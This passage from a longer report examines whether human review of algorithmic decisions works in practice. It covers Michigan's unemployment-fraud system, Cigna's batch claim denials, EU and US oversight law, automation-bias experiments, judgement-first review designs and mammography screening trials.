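An investigator who accepted that figure without checking it would have confirmed the fraud finding. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the investigator could have had causal power, self-control and good intentions but lacked epistemic access. The investigator needed weekly wages from the employer, which the agency said were often difficult to get, or a conversation with the claimant, rather than more time with the same file. Contacting the claimant produced new information in another 15% of the reversals.

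Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversals in the full review, the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A mismatch between two wage records cannot establish intent, which may partly explain why the computer did so badly alone. The agency stopped automated findings in August 2015 and began refunding more than $20.8 million. The claimants later settled their lawsuit for $20 million.

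### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The law and the company's own plans called for a doctor's judgement at the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that a system called PxDx compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepted for a given test or treatment. It marked mismatches for denial, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, in an average of 1.2 seconds each. PxDx needed no machine learning, but as with an AI recommendation, the system proposed a decision and a person approved it.

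Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims over the two months, or about 1.2 seconds per claim. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time. The former executive who built the system told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. Most of the claims were for a few hundred dollars, and a conventional denial could cost about as much to process, so a real human decision on each claim made little financial sense. Cigna could have paid the claims, as it had before, or said openly that a computer was rejecting them.

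Cigna's doctors could presumably have refused to sign a denial, so they may have had causal power. But former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and that monthly scorecards showed how many cases each doctor had cleared. If these accounts are right, nobody at Cigna examined any evidence, whereas the investigators in Michigan may have examined evidence that was misleading. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and denied nobody care.

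Patients sued Cigna, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case proceed. At that stage, a judge must accept the patients' allegations as true. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge found it unreasonable to read this as satisfied whenever a director "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision. The judge also wrote that doctors who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even provide oversight of the algorithm. However, Cigna produced undisputed evidence that PxDx had never processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

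No court has yet established what the doctors did. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, two plaintiffs remained, the lawyers were still questioning witnesses, and arguments over whether the case could proceed as a class action would run into 2027.

### When a score counts as the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

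In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot escape the rule by having an employee approve everything the computer produces. For the involvement to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements closely resemble causal power and epistemic access.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice (case C-634/21) extended the rule to the scoring that comes before a decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA, which could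 explain the score, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank would be responsible for a score it could not explain.

The ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another, so extending it to a bank's own analysts is an inference, though a natural one. It is also unclear whether blocking a single card payment affects a customer significantly enough for the ruling to apply. The question of whether it applies would become pressing in the invented screening programme if radiologists stopped reading the 900 unflagged mammograms, because a threshold alone would then decide that those women needed no further tests.

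Whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score is hard to measure. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case observed that a low score led to a refusal almost every time, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the score determined the decision. A better test is whether a different score would have changed it.

### British, Californian and American medical rules

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling (automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour). The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can do so through regulations.

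California's privacy regulations exempt a business from their rules on automated decisions only if the person deciding knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Someone who signs denials in batches without opening a file would clearly fail this test. Michigan's investigators might have passed it, because a person can understand the output, analyse everything in the file and have the authority to change the finding, but still confirm a false accusation if the wage figure in the file is wrong.

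In the US, FDA regulation of decision-support software depends partly on whether a health professional can judge its recommendations independently. Under a 2016 statute, the software is not a medical device if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information such as patient records or clinical guidelines, supports a health professional's decision, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the recommendations themselves. Software that outlines spots on mammograms analyses images, so it remains a device however carefully the radiologist reads them. The last condition requires only that independent review be possible, so software can meet it even if a busy clinician doesn't do the review.

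### Article 14, point by point

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. The provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

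The final text of Article 14(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table matches each one to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues connect with it.

| Point | What the person must be able to do | Condition | Invented screening programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access | The radiologist knows that the AI misses one cancer in six |
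| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Epistemic access, self-control | The radiologist knows that a missing flag may make them look less closely |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | The radiologist knows that only 5 in 100 flags are cancers |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Causal power, self-control | The radiologist can recall a woman whose mammogram has no flag |
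| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it | Causal power, self-control | Staff can switch off the flags if a new scanner makes them unreliable |

Sterz and colleagues note that the list contains hardly any equivalent of fitting intentions, because the law concerns conduct rather than motives. They add that Article 14(4) covers the system's output but does not mention its input. That omission would have mattered in Michigan, where the false weekly wage was an input. Article 26 fills some gaps by requiring deployers to ensure that the people responsible for oversight have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

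None of this is binding yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. Software like that in the invented screening programme would normally fall into this later group.

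The invented fraud queue would probably fall outside Article 14. The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. So a bank can have no duty under Article 14 to make its analysts' oversight effective but still have to determine whether its decisions are solely automated under the GDPR. The fraud exception wouldn't cover a European MiDAS, because the Act separately lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

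Article 22 of the GDPR and the FDA's rules remain in force in December 2026. The new British test has been in force since February. California's regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for automated decisions.

### Awareness of automation bias as a legal duty

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, which names automation bias, appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They object that it requires providers only to enable awareness of the bias, not to reduce it. Aviation research had already suggested that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so a provider could comply by displaying a warning that does not change how reviewers behave.

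They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that it should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface, but the deployer controls the workload, incentives and time available, which also affect how much people rely on a system. Article 26 requires deployers to train and support their staff but does not specifically mention automation bias. In the invented fraud queue, a software company could explain the bias well to the bank's analysts, but they might still rely too much on the system because the bank gives them only 72 seconds per payment.

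Enforcement would be difficult too. To prove that automation bias caused an error, an authority would have to show what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards being prepared under the AI Act should refer to current research on the bias.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and a court could read point (b) as one part of that broader duty. Lawmakers also had a practical reason to require only awareness of automation bias, since no known design eliminates it. But they could have required tests of whether reviewers catch errors without specifying how to eliminate the bias.

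### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

The Commission's own research centre has tested whether people resist a recommendation after someone warns them about its flaws. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. One version, the "generic" AI, used gender and nationality among its inputs, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out both, which cut its accuracy from about 91% to 85%. (Leaving them out doesn't guarantee fairness, since income, which the model kept, can reveal something about gender.)

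The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A random 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with the generic AI read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They could also see how much weight it gave to gender and nationality, and they were free to choose the applicant it had not recommended.

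Professionals given the generic AI followed it as readily as the others followed the fair one. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants were averse to algorithms and did not show automation bias. Participants did rely little on the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet this small influence reversed the overall preference between men and women. When recommendations consistently favor one group, reviewers can reject nearly half of them and still pass on the bias.

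Participants also overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own prejudices, as the researchers say, but the AI did not make this worse. Participants' stated preferences had about as much effect on their choices with either AI as without one.

The way the study paid participants limits what it shows about oversight in general. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and for most of them, always following the AI would have paid best. Rejecting a discriminatory recommendation could therefore cost them money. Many real employers create a similar conflict, and in follow-up interviews 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer's perspective. They did not express willingness to challenge company guidelines, and they asked for clearer advice on when to override. These professionals knew about the bias and had the power to choose differently,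 so they seem to have lacked an intention that fits the role, the condition Article 14 barely addresses.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight cannot prevent discrimination by itself and may perpetuate it. It recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

### Green's argument that oversight legitimises flawed systems

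Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, had made a broader case against such policies in 2022. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that rely on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they can make matters worse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms to influence serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
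2. This protects the public only if the person can recognise and correct the algorithm's errors.
3. People cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong outputs and override right ones.
4. The condition therefore leaves many errors in place, while it reassures the public and makes a flawed system easier to adopt.
5. When the system causes harm, blame shifts to the person overseeing it and away from the agency that chose it and the company that built it.

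Green concludes that agencies should have to justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before the system goes live.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people caught automated errors. In one, from 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screening reports of child abuse were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had distorted. The radiology experiments also found large differences between inexperienced and experienced readers. The premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about people. But Green needs only the weaker claim that nobody should assume a given group of reviewers can do the job, and the evidence supports that well.

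The fourth premise fits Cigna better than Michigan. Many states required a doctor to review denials on medical grounds, and PxDx supplied a doctor's signature. But Michigan let a computer make 40,195 fraud findings with no reviewer to legitimise them. Flawed systems can spread without an oversight requirement, so it is unclear how often the requirement is decisive. If it were removed, an agency might keep the system and drop the reviewer.

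*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overseeing a system whose drone crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash when they had no meaningful choice. This shows how overseers see their own part, which an employer or a court may see differently. Sterz and colleagues' definition supports the overseers' view, because under it a person without real power over the outcome isn't morally responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

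Sterz and colleagues reply to critics such as Green that human oversight shouldn't be dismissed before anyone has defined when it is effective. But Green would accept oversight that an agency has shown to work, so much of their disagreement is about who has to prove what, and when. Under the four conditions, the bank in the invented fraud queue could call its oversight effective once its analysts had enough time, information, authority and motivation. Green would first want to know how many of the AI's 40 daily errors they catch. His demand is safer, because the Commission's professionals had the authority to reject a recommendation and knew what was wrong with it, yet still let its bias through.

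## Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

Most of the reviewers described so far saw the recommendation before they had formed a view of their own. In a judgement-first order, the reviewer records a judgement before the system shows its recommendation. In the invented fraud queue, it would work like this:

1. The analyst opens a held payment and sees the addresses, the device and the card's history, but no recommendation.
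2. The analyst chooses "block" or "release", and perhaps rates their confidence in the choice.
3. The system saves that answer and shows its recommendation.
4. The analyst keeps the first answer or changes it, and the bank acts on the final answer.

An analyst who sees "release" at the start may never form a separate view of the payment. If they choose "block" first and then see "release", the disagreement gives them a reason to look again. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the French data protection regulator's research lab, compares five ways to combine a person's decision with a system's. Barot favours the two in which the person judges independently, but warns that people who have already decided may find it hard to change their minds.

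Judging the case first also creates an audit trail, which is partly why Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend it for people who oversee AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If an analyst chose "block", saw that the AI recommended "release" and switched, the bank would know that the recommendation probably changed the decision. However, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer and the recommendation agree, nobody can tell whether the analyst relied on the AI.

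Having the person judge the case first can't hide everything the system has concluded. The analyst in the invented queue knows that the system found the payment suspicious, because otherwise the payment would not be on hold. The bank can hide only the recommendation to block or release it.

### Early experiments

Researchers call judging the case first a form of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for steps, such as checklists, that interrupt a quick, intuitive decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI recommendations in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, press a button to see the suggestion, or wait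 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those with one of the three forcing designs did so 27% of the time, and those without AI did so 49% of the time. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ detectably, so the benefit may come from any interruption rather than from answering first. Accuracy over all the questions was about the same with and without forcing, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some correct suggestions. Participants tended to do better against wrong suggestions when they liked and trusted the system less.

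In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw a real AI system's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses. The system put a red flag next to a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be about equally likely to be real, so a jump in diagnoses there is mostly due to the flag. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%, so answering first roughly halved the flag's effect.

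Answering before seeing the AI's diagnosis did not improve accuracy, which was 90% for the radiologists who answered first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone. Those who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and they changed only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged (9% of cases, against 22%), but this difference is uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

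### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The experiments above used an AI with a steady error rate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation helps doctors when the system starts to fail. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten.

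The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers set its recommendations by hand, so that they were correct for 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign of a serious fault.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation. They could replay the recording before giving a final answer.

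Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the judgement-first group scored 52% and the AI-first group 65%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so the judgement-first group's final answers matched its wrong recommendation 48% of the time. Their first answers had not become less accurate over the four blocks, so they had not stopped listening carefully. They were right more often before they saw the recommendation than after.

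The experiment gives better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks, by more than chance would easily explain, but their overall accuracy was about the same. In the last block, the judgement-first group averaged 1.25 fewer correct answers out of ten recordings, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Individual scores varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 2 points in that group's favour to 27 points against it.

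Only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. The judgement-first group did not notice the decline more often, although in the last block the AI had contradicted every correct answer they gave.

### Doubting oneself before the AI

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. In the judgement-first group, participants' confidence in their first answers had clearly fallen by the third block, though those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. A doctor who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate might well conclude that their own judgement is wrong.

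*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment that fits this account. It examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% when they were most confident. If repeated disagreement with a failing system lowers reviewers' confidence, they could become more likely to accept its errors.

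The heart-sound data are only weak evidence for this, and Schlicker and colleagues call the finding exploratory. Participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only twice per block, and the trust ratings varied much more between people. A fall in trust would therefore take longer to detect even if both fell at the same speed. From the first block to the last, confidence in the final answers and trust both dropped by a little over a third of a point on a five-point scale.

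The study also has limits as a test of oversight. The participants did a single isolated task, with no patient to examine and almost no clinical information. The AI's failure was abrupt and, by the end, total. The mismatched picture appeared only in the block where the AI was always wrong, so nobody can say which of the two caused the poor results there. All the participants did the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may also have contributed.

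The first block of the experiment is the closest comparison to the invented fraud queue, where about 10% of the AI's recommendations are wrong every day. Each participant saw only one wrong recommendation in that block, which is far too few to show whether judging the case before seeing the recommendation helps with ordinary errors. The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on that order to reveal a breakdown.

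The veterinary radiologists nearly always kept their first answers, while the people listening to heart sounds gave up too many correct ones. Keeping the first answer seems to be more common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets and found that when advice conflicted with people's own judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people shopping online often did not revise their opinion at all when an AI summary appeared after the customer reviews. Judging first gives the reviewer two answers to compare, but it doesn't help them work out which is right.

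### An alert after the first reading

In the version of this approach used in German breast screening, radiologists are asked to reconsider only a few cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how radiologists using the AI read each mammogram before seeing any marks on it. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed where to look, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

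Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 and accepted it for 1,077, or 48%. Those acceptances led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have caught some of the cancers anyway. The German radiologists were far more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists, probably in part because their alerts were rare and covered only the AI's strongest suspicions. Accepting an alert was also a small step, because it sent the case to a consensus conference and did not recall the woman directly.

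The alert can correct a missed cancer but not a false alarm, since it appears only when the radiologist sees nothing suspicious. The first reading also isn't fully independent of the AI, because the software tags the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, 59% of the total, in the worklist. A radiologist who opens an untagged mammogram therefore knows that it was not classified as clearly normal. Radiologists still disagreed with some of the tags, sending 8,032 of the tagged examinations to consensus, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

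### Separate readings and a consensus meeting

A stronger form of independence is to have the person and the AI judge each case separately, so that the first reviewer doesn't have to weigh the AI's answer. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested this on 55,581 women in Stockholm in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's output in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman.

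Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer readers.

| Readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have found 11 more cancers with 73 fewer recalls. Per 100,000 women, it would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions. Even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading, as Dembrower and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument, radiologists would still save a lot of time. Using the AI alongside both radiologists found the most cancers, but it increased the number of discussions by almost half.

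A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, found a similar benefit but larger drawbacks. Among 15,356 women, the two radiologists and the AI together found 115 cancers. The AI missed 13 of these, including four aggressive triple-negative cancers, and the radiologists missed 10 that the AI found. Finding those 10 meant discussing 2,264 cases instead of 1,403 and recalling 838 women instead of 689, or about 86 extra discussions and 15 extra recalls for each additional cancer.

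The independence ends when the meeting starts, because the participants know who flagged the mammogram. In Stockholm, they recalled 27% of the women flagged by the AI and 40% of those flagged by at least one radiologist. Some women were in both groups. Among the recalled women, 29% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 15% of those flagged by a radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues think that when only the AI had flagged a mammogram, knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious "nudged" participants towards not recalling the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, also found cancer more often among recalled women flagged by the AI than among those flagged by a radiologist. This pattern could mean that participants demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag, which would be the opposite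 of automation bias. It could also mean that the AI's false alarms were easier to dismiss.

Barot would ideally have the third party decide without knowing who gave which answer. Some programmes don't have that independence even between radiologists. At Karolinska University Hospital, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

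### A second analyst as tie-breaker

Outside screening, few organisations have two people look at every case. Berger and colleagues studied an arrangement in which one person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie only if they disagree. They used more than 41,000 past decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and repeat offending, to calculate how it would have performed. In all ten datasets, it would have been more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It would have needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

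Suppose analysts in the invented fraud queue, working without the AI, had an 85% chance of judging any given payment correctly, and their errors were independent of the AI's.

- Of the 360 payments that the AI gets right, the first analyst would agree on 306. A second analyst would settle the other 54 and choose correctly on about 46.
- Of the 40 that the AI gets wrong, the first analyst would disagree with it on 34, and the second would support the first on about 29.

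The bank would get about 381 payments right, compared with 360 for the AI alone. The second analyst would decide 88 payments, which would take an hour and three quarters at 72 seconds each.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the errors are unrelated. A fraud that closely imitates the customer's normal shopping, for example, could mislead the analysts as well as the AI. If each analyst were right about only half of the AI's 40 errors, the first would disagree with the AI on 20 and the second would support the first on 10 of those. The bank would then get about 362 payments right, hardly more than the AI alone, and 30 of the AI's errors would go uncorrected.

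Berger and colleagues' data look more like this second case. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the same kind of advice directly. The arrangement still produced more correct decisions overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and tie-breakers supported it much more often when it was right. It would suit a bank that wants overall accuracy, but a bank mainly concerned with catching the AI's errors might do better with ordinary advice.

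### Time, staff and where the order fits

The evidence is mixed on whether judging first takes longer. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's output, perhaps because those who answered first spent so little time on that output. Schlicker and colleagues expect judging first to slow diagnosis, but note that it may help doctors keep their skills. In the German programme, the median reading took 99 seconds when the alert was involved and 30 seconds for other mammograms without a "normal" tag. The alert appeared for fewer than 1 in 100 women, so the extra time was manageable.

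Having people answer first may also make them less accepting of the AI. Veterinary radiologists who answered first called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among those who saw its output from the start, though this difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who see the first answer as a formality could pick any answer to reach the recommendation, so the bank would be recording judgements that nobody had made.

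If judging a payment before seeing the AI's recommendation took an extra 20 seconds, doing so for all 400 payments in the invented queue would add more than two hours to the analyst's day. Doing so for a random 40 would add 13 minutes. That sample would show how often the analysts' own judgement differs from the AI's and who changes their answer after seeing the recommendation. It would not protect the customers behind the other 360 payments, so sampling is mainly useful for learning about the reviewers.

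Having analysts judge first only in the hardest cases puts the extra effort where a second judgement is most likely to matter. The bank could choose payments whose scores are close to the threshold between blocking and releasing, where the AI is least certain. But if analysts learned that the recommendation is withheld at first only for borderline payments, they could infer that the AI was uncertain. Including some randomly chosen payments would make this harder to guess.

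Judging the case first is impractical in other settings. A doctor in an emergency may not have time to decide twice. An analyst who receives an AI agent's finished report on a payment would have to repeat much of the investigation to form a view before reading it. Breast screening is the easiest place to introduce separate readings, because most European programmes already pay for two.

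## What scores and explanations do to the reviewer's judgement

Besides asking reviewers to judge the case before they see the recommendation, designers can change how much information comes with it. If the system in the invented fraud queue gave its reasons for recommending "release", the analyst could in theory tell good reasons from bad ones and override the AI when it was wrong. But reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, and researchers have tested which effect is stronger.

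### How an explanation divides up a score

A feature-attribution explanation divides a model's score among the facts, or features, that went into it. In the invented fraud queue, the bank's model scores payments from 0 to 1,000. The average held payment scores 520, and the AI recommends blocking at 600 or above. The $900 camera payment scores 560, so the AI recommends releasing it.

| Feature (invented payment) | Effect on the score |
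|---|---|
| Shipping address first used today | +28 |
| Phone not seen before | +22 |
| Card in use for six years | −15 |
| Billing address matches the bank's record | −12 |
| Item is a camera | +9 |
| Order placed at 3 a.m. | +6 |
| All other features together | +2 |

The effects add up to 40, which is the gap between this payment's score and the average. The analyst can see that the new address and phone raised the score, and that the card's age and the billing address offset about half of that increase. But the effects only show how the model reached its score, not whether the customer is genuine. A thief using a long-standing customer's card details would also have a six-year-old card and a matching billing address, and both would still lower the score.

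The explanation also depends on the method that produces it. LIME scores thousands of altered copies of the payment and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP averages how much the score changes when each feature is added to different combinations of the others. TreeInterpreter follows the payment through the model's decision trees and records how each branch moves the prediction. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) applied all three to the same fraud model and displayed the six most important features for each payment. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of those features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%. Switching from TreeInterpreter to LIME could therefore give an analyst mostly different reasons for the same score.

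### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or decline real past payments to a large online merchant. The model was uncertain about all of these payments. The analysts worked first with the payment data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation added too, which showed in red what raised the score and in green what lowered it. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing at random would have given 50% accuracy.

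Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same analysts and merchant. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate doubtful payments, and used 500 payments in each condition instead of 200 or 300.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time per case, 2022 | Escalated, 2022 | Money lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
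| Data only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s | 2.6–3.2% | 9.7–11.6% |

In the 2021 study, analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy fell to little better than random guessing. Adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but the difference from the score alone could be due to chance. The evidence that the score reduced accuracy is also modest (p = 0.08).

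The last column of the table comes from a measure that Amarasinghe and colleagues call percent dollar regret. Accuracy treats a missed $2,000 fraud and a blocked $20 order as equal, so they weighted errors by their cost to the merchant. With their chosen values, the formula comes to:

money lost = (0.8 × value of honest payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds released) ÷ (4 × value of all honest payments)

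The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth three times the sale. The 4 is the sale plus those future purchases. The 3 covers the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. If every payment in the invented fraud queue were worth $100, following the AI would lose 4.8% and releasing everything would lose 13.2%.

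By this measure, the score brought no detectable improvement in 2022. The analysts caught about 49% of the frauds with or without it. Their accuracy rose because they blocked fewer honest payments (12% instead of 19%), but that error costs less than missing a fraud.

Most of the time saving came from analysts settling more cases themselves, and much less came from faster reading. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every escalated payment, so the fall in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case.

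Explanations slowed the analysts down again and did not improve their decisions, but they did make the analysts more confident. The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with an explanation, depending on the method. Confidence and losses were both highest with LIME, though the difference in losses could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried placebo explanations. Some listed features picked at random, and others listed irrelevant details such as the seconds on the payment's time stamp. The analysts rated this information as much poorer but performed about as well as they did with genuine explanations. They could evidently recognise a bad explanation, but the genuine ones gave them little they could use.

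Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, found much the same with simulated analysts. They trained models to spot fraud from the information the real analysts had seen, and adding explanations made no detectable difference. Their samples were small, but the result is unsurprising because a feature attribution adds no new fact about the payment. It can help only by drawing attention to something the analyst would otherwise have overlooked or misjudged.

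### Why the two experiments disagree

The share of payments that were fraudulent explains part of the disagreement. If only 15% of payments in the 2021 study had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of honest payments, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Data alone would no longer have produced higher accuracy than explanations.

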